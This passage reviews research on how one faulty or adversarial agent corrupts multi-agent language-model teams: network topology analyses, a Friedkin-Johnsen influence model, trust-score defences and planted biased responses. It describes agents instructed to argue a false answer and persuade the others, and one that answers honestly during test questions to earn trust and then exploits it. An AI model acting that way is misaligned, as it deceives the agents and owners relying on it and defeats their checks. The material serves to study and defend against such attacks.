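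Another test used prompts that made five of six GPT-3.5 agents write harmful content. The sixth agent's output stayed mild, with an average toxicity score of 0.097, compared with 0.920 for the other five. However, the sixth agent never received the harmful request and was only told to "engage in a multi-agent discussion". In one printed example, it asked the others what question they were supposed to answer.

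### Where the faulty agent sat

Yu and colleagues calculated three scores from the shape of each network, without running any agents. Network efficiency measures how close the agents are to one another on average. Eigenvector centrality measures how well connected the faulty agent is, with more weight for links to agents that are themselves well connected. Attack path vulnerability, their own measure, is based on the number of shortest paths between agents that the faulty agent starts or relays. Together, these scores reveal the position of the faulty agent:

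| Network | Two-way links | Efficiency | Centrality | Path vulnerability | Faulty agent's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 0.580 | 0.232 | 0.167 | one end |
| Cycle | 6 | 0.667 | 0.408 | 0.400 | any (all are alike) |
| Binary tree | 5 | 0.600 | 0.512 | 0.567 | root |
| Star | 10 | 0.833 | 0.544 | 0.500 | hub |
| Fully connected | 15 | 1.000 | 0.408 | 0.167 | any (all are alike) |

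The star's scores don't fit an ordinary star. Efficiency is the average, over all pairs of agents, of 1 divided by the number of steps between them. Six agents form 15 pairs. In an ordinary star, the hub is one step from each of the five leaves, and the ten pairs of leaves are two steps apart. The efficiency is therefore (5 × 1 + 10 × ½) / 15 = 0.667, but the published value is 0.833.

If the leaves also form a ring, the network is a wheel. Ten pairs of agents are linked directly and the other five are two steps apart, so the efficiency is (10 × 1 + 5 × ½) / 15 = 0.833, which matches the published value.

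Centrality confirms this and also locates the faulty agent. By definition, an agent's centrality multiplied by a constant λ equals the sum of its neighbours' centralities. The hub of a wheel has five neighbours on the rim, and each rim agent has the hub and two other rim agents as neighbours. With h for the hub and r for a rim agent:

- λh = 5r
- λr = h + 2r

The second equation gives h = (λ − 2)r. Substituting this into the first gives λ² − 2λ − 5 = 0, so λ = 1 + √6 ≈ 3.449 and h ≈ 1.449r. The squares of all six values must add up to 1, so h² + 5r² = 1, which gives r ≈ 0.375 and h ≈ 0.544. The value of h matches the published value, so the faulty agent is at the hub. The hub of an ordinary star would have a centrality of 0.707.

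The same kind of calculation gives 0.232 for the end of a six-agent chain and 0.512 for the root of the tree. It also shows that the chain's links run both ways, because a one-way chain would have an efficiency of only 0.290. Agents in *NetSafe*'s chain therefore talk to their neighbours on both sides, unlike those in a production line such as MetaGPT.

The appendix compares different positions for the faulty agent on CSQA, and its results are consistent with these positions. Its scores for the chain's first agent, the tree's root and the star's centre exactly match those from the main experiment. In the first version of the paper, Yu and colleagues also identify the faulty agent as Agent 1 and note that Agent 6 is linked to it in the cycle but not in the chain. Agent 6 scored about ten points lower in the cycle.

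### Are fewer links safer?

The experiment can't show whether the extra links or the faulty agent's position caused the damage, because the two changed together. In the chain, which has few links, the faulty agent sits at the end of the row, where only one normal agent reads it. The star has twice as many links, and all five normal agents read the faulty agent at its hub. Even changing the chain to a cycle, which adds a single link, gives the faulty agent a second reader.

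The number of links is a poor predictor of how these teams fared. The chain and the tree both have five links, yet on Fact the tree lost nearly twice as many points as the chain. The cycle, with six links, and the fully connected team, with fifteen, both finished ahead of the tree on all three sets of questions. Yu and colleagues write that the star and the fully connected team were typically the weakest, but the fully connected team came second on Fact, third on CSQA and first on GSMath.

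The most useful comparison is between the star and the fully connected team, because the faulty agent reaches all five normal agents directly in both. In the wheel-shaped star, each normal agent reads the faulty hub and two other normal agents, so one message in three contains the false answer. In the fully connected team, each reads the faulty agent and four normal ones, so the share falls to one in five. The extra links carry corrections as well as errors. On Fact, where about 94% of first answers are right, those four normal agents will usually all disagree with the faulty one.

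The GSMath scores show the benefit of those links. The fully connected team with a faulty agent improved from 87.08 to 89.56 by the third round, then began to decline. In the baseline run, the team made a similar early gain, from 86.87 to 89.53, and stayed near that level.

Two other results fit this explanation. With a second faulty agent, the share of false messages in the fully connected team rose from one in five to two in five, and the team lost most of its advantage over the star. A six-agent star with two centres ended at 81.18 on Fact, over 14 points above the ordinary star. If the faulty agent was again at a centre, the leaves could compare it with a sound centre.

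Yu and colleagues moved the faulty agent to different positions on CSQA and found little change in the final score, which counts against position as the main cause. The star ended at 55.46 with the faulty agent on the rim and 53.54 with it at the hub. The tree ended at 58.03 with it one step below the root and 57.48 with it at the root. In the chain, moving it from first place to second means one more agent reads its output, but the final score rose from 65.35 to 67.50.

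The star recovered only two points, much less than it should have if position mattered greatly. This may be partly because its leaves form a ring, so a faulty agent on the rim still has three readers instead of the one it would have in an ordinary star. The test also looks noisy. With the faulty agent in second position, the chain's score jumped five points between rounds seven and eight and finished above the baseline run's 65.75. In the main experiment, no CSQA score moved by more than about two points from one round to the next.

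Position mattered more in later studies. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), a faulty agent's success rate was 0.65 at the hub of a six-agent star, 0.33 in a fully connected team, and 0.24 at a leaf of the star. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), errors that started with central agents spread faster and further than those from the edge. The rule about links does not hold in general either. In *MESA* (2026), corrupting a single channel did more harm on average in chains and rings than in denser networks.

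The first version of *NetSafe* listed distance from the faulty agent as a second trait of safe networks, along with having few links. The published version replaced distance with small team size, but distance accounts for much of how the networks rank in accuracy on Fact. The normal agents are on average 3 steps from the faulty agent in the chain, 1.8 in the cycle, 1.6 in the tree and 1 in the star, and accuracy falls in the same order. The fully connected team is the exception. Its average distance is also 1, but it has the second-best score, and each normal agent in it has four normal neighbours to consult.

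### Why the graph scores seemed to predict so little

Yu and colleagues ranked the networks by each graph score and used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with the ranking by final accuracy. Tau is the number of pairs of networks that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, which is ten for five networks. A tau of 1 means the rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

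| Graph score | Fact | CSQA | GSMath | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.20 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0.067 |
| Centrality | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.10 | −0.567 |
| Path vulnerability | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.367 |

They conclude that only path vulnerability had some success and that the standard measures had none. For centrality, they misread the minus sign. A more central faulty agent should do more damage, so a good measure of its influence should rise as accuracy falls. On Fact and CSQA, in nine of the ten pairs of networks, the one with higher centrality has lower accuracy. The tenth pair, the cycle and the fully connected team, is tied on centrality.

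Path vulnerability should also rise as accuracy falls. Counting its pairs the same way as for the other two scores gives −0.70 on Fact, −0.50 on CSQA and −0.30 on GSMath. Yu and colleagues evidently reversed the sign for this measure but not for centrality, and their 0.10 for CSQA doesn't match the published accuracies. With the same sign convention for both, centrality averages −0.57 and path vulnerability −0.50, so centrality, the standard measure, did no worse than the new one.

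Efficiency predicted poorly on Fact and CSQA because it describes the whole network and would be the same wherever the faulty agent was placed. It also treats every short path as equally important, although a short path can bring an agent a correction as easily as an error. On GSMath, where discussion helped the better-connected teams, higher efficiency went with higher accuracy.

Centrality doesn't distinguish the cycle from the fully connected team. All six agents have equivalent positions in each, so every agent scores 1/√6, or 0.408, even though a faulty agent has two readers in the cycle and five in the fully connected team. No score of this kind could have done reliably well on GSMath, because the final accuracies there are so close that chance may have decided part of their order.

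## One agent that will not change its mind

The faulty agent in *NetSafe* defended its false answer for all ten rounds, while the other agents were free to change theirs. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, March 2026) uses an equation from the social sciences to calculate how much of a team's outcome one such agent controls from the hub of a star, from a leaf, and in a fully connected team. In experiments with six language models, the agent's influence in these three positions ranked in the order the equation predicts. The equation describes less reliably how agents weigh each other's messages.

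### Persuasive adversaries in the debates of 2024

In an earlier paper, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three agents debate multiple-choice questions over three rounds and took the majority's answer. They gave one agent a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it after each round to keep that answer. The questions came from four tests, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law.

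With GPT-3.5, the team's accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points between the first round and the last, depending on the test. With GPT-4o, it fell by at most 6 points and rose on two of the four tests. The adversary apparently ran on the same model as its teammates, so these figures can't separate the effect of a model's persuasiveness from the effect of its resistance to persuasion.

Longer debates, of up to nine rounds, gave no protection; agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. Larger teams, with up to six agents, scored higher overall, but their accuracy fell by a similar amount from round to round. A warning about a possible adversary helped some models but not others. The models are long out of date, and the experiment did not explain when one persistent agent wins.

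### The Friedkin-Johnsen equation

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published their model in 1990 to describe how people in a group influence each other's opinions. In the version that Abedini and colleagues use, an agent's next belief mixes its first belief, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs:

b_i(t+1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)

- b_i(t) is agent i's belief in round t. It is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer, that add up to 1.
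- s_i is the agent's first belief, before it has read any messages.
- γ_i (gamma) is its stubbornness, the share of each new belief that comes from its first belief.
- α_i (alpha) divides the remainder between the agent's current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. An agent with an α of 1 ignores its neighbours.
- w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to neighbour j. The weights that an agent gives its neighbours add up to 1, and Σ_j means a sum over all of them.

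Suppose an agent began 90% sure of an answer and is now 70% sure, while its neighbours average 40%. If γ is 0.2 and α is 0.5, the initial belief has a weight of 0.2, the current belief has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the neighbours' average has the remaining 0.4. The agent's next belief is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.62, or 62%.

The agents never do this calculation. They exchange ordinary text and report their probabilities in each round, and the researchers afterwards fit γ, α and w to those reports.

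### Why one stubborn agent is enough

Suppose the normal agents are completely agreeable, with a γ of 0 (no lasting attachment to their first beliefs) and an α below 1. The faulty agent has an α of 1, so it never changes its belief. In a connected team, every normal agent ends up with the faulty agent's belief, no matter how many normal agents there are or how little weight they give the faulty agent.

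This happens because the discussion can't settle anywhere else. Once beliefs stop changing, each normal agent's belief equals the weighted average of its neighbours' beliefs. For the normal agent whose belief is furthest from the faulty agent's, this is only possible if all its neighbours' beliefs are equally far away. The same is then true of their neighbours, and so on along the links until one of the neighbours is the faulty agent, whose distance is zero. The largest distance is therefore zero, so every normal agent holds the faulty agent's belief. Intuitively, the normal agents' first beliefs enter the discussion once and are averaged away, while the faulty agent contributes its belief at full strength in every round.

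The position of the faulty agent still affects the speed. The table applies the equation to six agents with an α of 0.5 and equal weights for all neighbours. The normal agents begin with no belief in the false answer, and the figures give the probability they later assign to it:

| Faulty agent | After 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub (belief of each leaf) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.999 |
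| In a fully connected team (belief of each normal agent) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Leaf (belief of each other leaf) | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 |

All three teams would eventually reach 1, but an experiment that stops after ten rounds would show large differences between them. A higher α only slows the process. The normal agents need a γ above zero to resist permanently.

### The faulty agent's share of the outcome

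When the normal agents keep some attachment to their first beliefs, the team settles on a compromise. Setting an agent's next belief equal to its current one and solving the equation gives its final belief:

final belief = (1 − ψ) × first belief + ψ × weighted average of the neighbours' final beliefs

Here ψ (psi) equals (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − α + γα). It measures how strongly the neighbours influence an agent in the long run, from 0 for an agent that never changes its mind to 1 for a completely agreeable one. For example, an α of 0.5 and a γ of one third give a ψ of 0.5.

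Abedini and colleagues define the faulty agent's share, r, as the part of the team's average final belief that comes from the faulty agent's first belief. If the faulty agent is certain of the false answer and everyone else starts by ruling it out, r is the average probability of the false answer at the end, with the faulty agent included. N is the number of agents and w is the weight that the faulty agent gets from the agents that read it:

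- Hub: r = 1/N + (N − 1)ψ / N
- Fully connected: r = 1/N + (N − 1)ψw / (N(1 − ψ(1 − w)))
- Leaf: r = 1/N + ψw(1 + (N − 2)ψ) / (N(1 − ψ²(1 − w)))

The term 1/N is the faulty agent's own belief, and the rest is its influence on the others. For six agents, a ψ of 0.5 and a w of 0.2 (equal attention to five neighbours), the shares are:

- Hub: 1/6 + 5 × 0.5 / 6 = 0.167 + 0.417 ≈ 0.58
- Fully connected: 1/6 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.2 / (6 × 0.6) = 0.167 + 0.139 ≈ 0.31
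- Leaf: 1/6 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 / (6 × 0.8) = 0.167 + 0.063 ≈ 0.23

The weight w does not appear in the formula for the hub, because a leaf's only neighbour is the hub. A faulty leaf has the least influence because the hub mixes its own first belief into whatever it passes on.

The order is the same for any team of three or more agents and any ψ and w between 0 and 1. The published proof uses different expressions for the shares, but the order also follows from the formulas above. The influence term for the fully connected team is the hub's term multiplied by w / (1 − ψ(1 − w)), which is below 1. The leaf's term has a smaller numerator and a larger denominator than the fully connected team's.

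The formulas also show that in a team of six, a faulty hub controls more than half of the outcome once ψ exceeds 0.4. With a ψ of 0.5, a faulty agent in a fully connected team would need more than two thirds of each normal agent's attention to control that much. A faulty leaf could not do so even with all of the hub's attention.

### Six models and ten rounds

To test the predicted order, the researchers ran teams of six agents on Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 3 14B, all from 2025 and early 2026. Each team answered 100 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense, and 100 from ToolBench, where the agents had to choose which of five named software tools was right for a request. Every agent first answered alone, and then the team held ten rounds of discussion.

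The faulty agent received a randomly chosen wrong answer and was told to present it as its own view, rebut objections and persuade at least 60% of the other agents. Other instructions set how persuasive and how agreeable the normal agents were, in four combinations.

The attack success rate covers only questions that all the normal agents got right by the end of a baseline run. It is the share of normal agents' answers to these questions that were right before the discussion and wrong after ten rounds. Averages over both tasks and all four combinations, calculated from the paper's detailed results, give the following rates:

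| Model | Faulty hub | Fully connected | Faulty leaf | No faulty agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| All six | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

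For every model, a faulty hub did the most damage on average, followed by a faulty agent in a fully connected team and then a faulty leaf. The evidence is much stronger for the hub's place in this order than for the other two. The faulty hub did more damage than the faulty agent in a fully connected team in 47 of the 48 combinations of model, task and instructions. The faulty leaf did less damage than that agent in only 37, and for GPT-OSS-120B the two averages differ by about a point.

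The overall rates of 0.65, 0.33 and 0.24 are close to the calculated shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23, but they measure different things. The rates count how often normal agents changed their answers, while the shares are amounts of belief and include the faulty agent's own. When the faulty agent's belief is excluded, the same calculation gives the normal agents an average probability of 0.50, 0.17 and 0.08 for the false answer. An agent that assigns 0.17 to the false answer still gives the right one, so if every agent behaved as in the calculation, nobody in the fully connected team would change its answer. In the experiment, a third did. The values of ψ and w were also chosen as an example, not estimated from the experiment. The measurements therefore confirm only the order of the three positions.

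The results agree with *NetSafe*, where the star with a faulty hub lost the most accuracy on simple facts. Abedini and colleagues suggest that stars, a common design for systems with an orchestrator, have a smaller safety margin than fully connected teams. Whether they do depends on which agent is likely to be faulty. If all six agents are equally likely to be faulty, the expected rate for the star is (0.65 + 5 × 0.24) / 6 = 0.31, slightly lower than the 0.33 for the fully connected team. The star is clearly worse if an attacker can target the hub, or if the hub's job makes it more prone to error.

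### How well the equation describes the discussions

For each combination of model and task, the researchers fitted the equation to the reported beliefs and calculated R², a score that is 1 for a perfect fit. The models' average scores ranged from 0.85 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. When the researchers fitted the equation only to beliefs up to round seven and used it to predict rounds eight to ten, the scores were between 0.77 and 0.97.

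The prompts may partly explain these high scores. An agent with high agreeableness is told to move its belief 70–80% of the way towards a neighbour's answer. One with medium agreeableness is told to move 30–40% of the way if the neighbour has found a real flaw. Agents that follow these instructions take something like a weighted average, which is what the equation describes.

Late rounds can also be easy to predict because little changes in them. In one discussion from the paper, a user wanted to send a text message, and all five normal agents on Gemini 3 Flash at first chose the SMS_v2 tool. The faulty agent, a leaf, argued that this obvious name was a trap and that the right tool was petFood. The hub switched to petFood after one round, and the other four leaves switched after two. The team then stayed unanimous until round ten, so a forecast of no change after round seven would have been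 almost perfect.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, avoid this problem by scoring the equation on the changes between rounds. They had three agents, none of them faulty, diagnose diseases from symptoms over five rounds, with each agent reading only one other. The equation's average R² was 0.30 to 0.37 on the discussions used to fit it and only 0.04 to 0.12 on new ones. The teams of six used different models and a different task, so these figures don't show how the equation would score on changes in those teams.

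In some of their discussions, an agent's confidence in the right answer also rose above the highest confidence any agent started with. The Friedkin-Johnsen equation can't produce this, since an average never exceeds the largest number in it. Pokharel and Dantu therefore added a hidden belief that keeps pulling on each agent. This raised the score on new discussions to 0.44 for Llama-3.1-70B, but it didn't help for Qwen3-32B and made the predictions for gpt-oss-20b much worse.

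Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, found a similar pull in larger networks that discussed contested topics. Whatever their starting opinions, the agents drifted towards one that depended on the model and the topic. Including this drift in predictions of the average opinion reduced the error by up to 88%. Such a pull would presumably help the normal agents when their model leans towards the right answer, and the faulty agent otherwise.

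The calculated shares also assume that a faulty agent gets a fifth of the hub's attention when it is one of five equally weighted neighbours. In the petFood discussion, it must have received far more. After one round, the hub gave petFood, the wrong tool, a probability of 0.8, although its other four neighbours had all chosen the right one. Each of those four must have given petFood less than 0.5, so with equal weights the hub could not have gone above 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

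Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) offer a likely reason in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original study. They found that γ, α and w change from question to question, and that the agents most confident relative to the others tend to gain the most influence. This is useful when confidence reflects competence, but a faulty agent that always claims to be certain can exploit it.

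### Larger teams and more stubborn agents

The formulas predict that adding normal agents helps a great deal in a fully connected team and very little against a faulty hub. With a ψ of 0.5 and equal attention to all neighbours, the faulty agent's share changes as follows:

| Team size | Faulty hub | Fully connected | Faulty leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 agents | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 6 agents | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
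| 8 agents | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Very large team | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In the experiments with four to eight agents, on five of the models, larger teams also generally had lower attack success rates, with the smallest benefit when the hub was faulty. However, the zeros in the last row depend on attention being divided equally. If a faulty agent keeps a fifth of everyone's attention regardless of team size, its share in a fully connected team levels off at 0.17 as the team grows.

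The researchers also varied the normal agents' instructions. These are the average attack success rates over all models, tasks and positions:

| Normal agents | High agreeableness | Medium agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Low persuasiveness | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Medium persuasiveness | 0.48 | 0.26 |

(One caption in the paper calls agreeableness "stubbornness", which would reverse the result. The faulty agent has the lowest setting, so the label must mean agreeableness.)

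Abedini and colleagues write that making the normal agents more persuasive gave the most consistent improvement. In these averages, lower agreeableness gave larger improvements (14 and 22 points) than higher persuasiveness did (3 and 10 points).

Two models did the opposite in fully connected teams. When agreeableness fell from high to medium, the attack success rate rose from about 0.05 to 0.14 for GPT-OSS-120B and from about 0.03 to 0.16 for GPT-5 mini. The formula can't account for this, because the faulty agent's share always increases with ψ. A likely explanation is that most of each agent's neighbours were sound, which also seems to have protected *NetSafe*'s fully connected team. Under the high-agreeableness instructions, an agent should shift its belief even further when several neighbours agree. The agreeable agents of both models did much worse as leaves whose only neighbour was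 a faulty hub, because they had no majority to follow.

Stubborn agents resist justified corrections as well as false answers, and a team of them may never agree on anything. The researchers therefore looked for a defence that weakens the faulty agent and leaves the others open to persuasion.

### Trust weights from questions with known answers

In this defence, the system's owner gives every agent a trust score between 0 and 1. The software prints the score beside the agent's messages, and the prompt instructs agents to follow the most trusted among them, even against a majority. The owner bases the scores on test questions with known answers, and counts only the first answer each agent gives, before others can influence it.

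The "warmup" version tests the agents on ten questions before the real work begins. An agent's score is the square of its accuracy, so 80% correct gives 0.64, and it stays fixed from then on. In the "sparse" version, every agent starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of the questions during the work itself. A combined version does both. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over both tasks and the three positions:

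| Faulty agent's behaviour and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, no defence | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always wrong, sparse | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Always wrong, warmup | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Honest during warmup, warmup | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Honest during warmup, combined | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

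The warmup helped every model against an agent that is always wrong. The sparse version helped four and made MiniMax-M2.5 worse, although the paper's text describes the decrease as consistent. A faulty agent that gave right answers during the warmup earned a high score, and the defence then worked in its favour. Three of the five models were still worse off with the combined version than with no defence. This faulty agent had the advantage of knowing exactly which questions belonged to the warmup.

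The main limitation is the need for known answers. The sparse version needs them for a fifth of the team's actual work, and a team rarely gets questions that somebody has already answered. Separate test questions are easier to find, but they only expose an agent that also fails on them. The faulty agent in the first three rows was easy to catch because it was wrong every time. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might target only decisions that the test questions don't cover, and an honest agent with one bad source would probably pass as well.

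### An agent that is wrong in good faith

Becker, Wahle and colleagues study such an agent in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. Three agents debated for up to five turns, and one, two or all of them had read a passage with a false fact. No agent was told to deceive or persuade. The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B and answered questions about common sense, moral judgement and general facts. The researchers used only passages that two language models had judged misleading, so the debates tested particularly effective misinformation.

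They compared each debate with a majority vote among three agents that never exchanged messages, with the same number having read the false passage as in the debate. This separates the effect of discussion from the effect of having more sound agents than faulty ones. With one faulty agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote without discussion. On moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse when the team decided by voting, because the faulty agent persuaded some of the others instead of being outvoted. When two or three agents had read the passage, discussion raised accuracy by up to 24 points under voting, though less reliably for Llama-3.3.

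The faulty agent disagreed with 50–93% of its neighbours' answers, depending on the model and task, compared with 7–39% for a normal agent. This gave it more opportunities to change another agent's answer. But when a normal agent disagreed with a neighbour, it was no more likely to adopt the neighbour's answer if that neighbour was the faulty agent.

Other agents adopted the faulty agent's answer in 24–62% of cases when it spoke last in each turn, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. The last speaker also decided the team's answer under the rule the researchers call consensus. With one faulty agent, voting did better than consensus on moral questions for all three models, mostly because of debates in which the faulty agent spoke last.

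An agent acting in good faith can still be hard to correct. In five-agent debates on common-sense questions, only 10–36% of the faulty agents that began with the wrong answer ended with the right one. The normal agents usually won by outvoting them. A false passage in an agent's prompt may act much like stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen equation, because it keeps pulling the agent back to its first belief.

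This kind of agent does respond to a simple warning. Becker and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt saying that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting, with significant improvements in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. With only one faulty agent, accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points on common-sense questions and, for GPT-OSS-120B, on moral ones. The warning did not significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true.

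## Replacing a single message and tracing what changes

The faulty agents in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* defended a false answer for ten rounds. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner and colleagues replaced an agent's response with an error only once and counted how many later decisions differed from the baseline run. Decisions changed most in chains and in cycles, where the last agent reports back to the first. In fully connected teams, decisions hardly changed until the researchers replaced the responses of four of the five agents.

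### The planted response

The agents judge people from a short profile. In one task, they decide whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In the other two, they predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years and whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Every agent reads the whole profile, answers True or False, and gives a reason in up to 50 words.

The planted response is always True for a man and False for a woman, and the reason given is an overt stereotype. For women in the income task, it ends with "It is well known that women don't earn that much money." The wording is deliberately extreme to make the bias unmistakable. A plausible factual error might spread differently.

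Each task has 1,000 people, 250 for each combination of gender and correct answer. The planted answer is therefore right for half of them, and a team that always copied it would score 50%. This makes accuracy a poor measure of how far the planted response spreads.

All five agents in a team ran on the same model. The researchers used three small Qwen models from Alibaba (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) and two Gemma models from Google (Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B). Qwen3-8B also ran in thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

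### Who answers when

| Topology | Order of answers | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All five agents answer alone, then revise twice, each time after reading the other four | Majority of the last answers |
| Mesh | The same, but each agent reads only three others | Majority of the last answers |
| Star | The hub answers alone, each leaf answers after reading the hub, and the hub answers again after reading all four leaves | The hub's second answer |
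| Chain | A1 answers alone, then A2 to A5 answer in turn, each after reading the agent before it | A5's answer |
| Cycle | As in the chain, but A1 then answers again after reading A5 | A1's second answer |

(The mesh's links can't all run both ways, since five agents with three neighbours each would need seven and a half links.)

The researchers never replace a response that decides the team's answer. In fully connected teams and meshes, they replace the responses of one to four agents, in either the first or second round. In the star, they replace the hub's first response or those of one to four leaves. In chains and cycles, they replace one response at a time.

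When an agent answers again, it still sees its earlier answer, even if the researchers planted it. In the fully connected team and the mesh, all five agents answer normally in the last round, even if the researchers replaced four of their earlier responses. This is a much milder test than *NetSafe*'s, where the faulty agents never stopped arguing.

### Counting changed decisions

An agent's decision divergence is the share of cases in which its decision in the injected run differs from its decision in the same round of the baseline run. Chataigner and colleagues call the divergence "induced" if the agent only received the error from others, and "continued" if they had replaced one of the agent's own earlier responses. For a whole network, they average the divergence over each agent's later decisions, then across agents.

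Bias adoption is the share of cases in which an agent switched to the planted answer, minus the share in which the agent switched away from it. System decision divergence is the share of cases in which the team's final answer changed.

Suppose the last agent in a chain judges four people. The table shows its decisions in the baseline run and in two possible injected runs:

| Person | Correct | Planted | Baseline run | Injected run X | Injected run Y |
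|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | True | False | True | False | False |
| Man 1 | True | True | False | True | False |
| Man 2 | False | True | False | False | False |
| Woman 2 | False | False | False | False | True |

In run X, a right answer becomes wrong (Woman 1) and a wrong answer becomes right (Man 1). Accuracy stays at 75%, but decision divergence is 50% because two of the four decisions change. Both change towards the planted answer, so bias adoption is (2 − 0) / 4 = 0.5. This agent decides for the team, so system decision divergence is also 50%.

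Run Y has the same divergence, but one change went towards the planted answer (Woman 1) and the other away from it (Woman 2). Bias adoption is therefore (1 − 1) / 4 = 0, although accuracy fell to 25%.

The researchers also measured fairness with the equal opportunity difference. Among people whose correct answer is True, this is the gap between the share of men and the share of women whom the team labels True. With Qwen3-8B, planted responses widened this gap by up to 0.70 in the chain, 0.61 in the cycle and 0.25 in the fully connected team.

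This measure can miss a change in which gender the agent favours. The baseline run recognises the woman who earns over $50,000 and misses the man, while run X does the opposite. The gap is 1 both times. Chataigner and colleagues call the measure signed, but their formula subtracts the smaller share from the larger, so the result is never negative. In their chain of Gemma-4-12B agents, replacing A4's response changed up to 20% of the final decisions, yet hardly moved the fairness gap.

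### Changes without any injection

To measure natural variation, the researchers ran each baseline five times with different random seeds and compared all ten pairs of runs. Decisions almost never differed for Gemma and for Qwen3-8B without thinking, but they often differed for the other models. With Qwen3.5-9B, natural divergence was between 16% and 39%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Planted responses in the chain and cycle did not push this model's divergence beyond its natural range, so any effect they had can't be distinguished from natural variation.

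*CausalOdyssey* (2026), a study of a system that ranks possible rare diseases, shows how misleading such variation can be. The researchers removed agents that start work only after the ranking is finished and so cannot affect it, but accuracy on 624 cases still moved by up to 2.4 points between runs.

The comparison in *Corrupting Ties* is slightly uneven, because each injected run has the same seed as its baseline run, while the baseline runs compared with each other have different seeds. If sharing a seed removes some random differences, the comparison overstates natural variation and understates the effect of the injection. Sharing a seed can't remove all random differences, because the models ran on vLLM, which doesn't guarantee reproducible results by default, according to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page. Repeating a baseline run with the same seed would have measured the differences that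 remain.

### Where decisions changed

Qwen3-8B without thinking gives the clearest results, because it varies little by itself and reacts strongly to planted responses. These are its averages over the three tasks:

| Planted response | Whose later decisions | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, four agents | all agents | 12% |
| Mesh, four agents | all agents | 10% |
| Star, hub | leaves | 27% |
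| Star, hub | hub | 22% |
| Star, one to three leaves | hub | almost none |
| Star, all four leaves | hub | 13.5% |
| Chain, A1 | A2 | 25% |
| Chain, A2 | A3 | 32% |
| Cycle, A4 | A1 (final) | 28% |
| Cycle, A5 | A1 (final) | 14% |

Much of this pattern depends on what information an agent has when it reads the planted text. A leaf that reads a planted hub and an A2 that reads a planted A1 each have the profile, one biased message and no earlier decision of their own, and their rates are almost equal, at 27% and 25%. The hub's influence comes from reaching four such agents at once, and its own planted answer also stays in its history. This agrees with the large share the Friedkin-Johnsen equation gives a hub.

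Agents that had already made a decision were harder to sway. When the researchers planted all four leaves, every message the hub received was biased, and it changed 13.5% of its decisions. A1 changed 14% after a single planted message from A5, so four copies of the same text were no more persuasive than one. With even one normal leaf among the four, the hub hardly changed at all. (For Qwen3-8B with thinking and the two Qwen3.5 models, the hub's divergence did grow with the number of planted leaves.)

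The 28% in the cycle doesn't fit this pattern. When the researchers replace A4's response, A5 reads the stereotype and passes on a decision in its own words. A1's response then changes twice as often as when A1 reads the stereotype directly. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that A1 detects the open bias but not a paraphrase of it. If so, the experiment's crude text understates the effect a disguised error would have.

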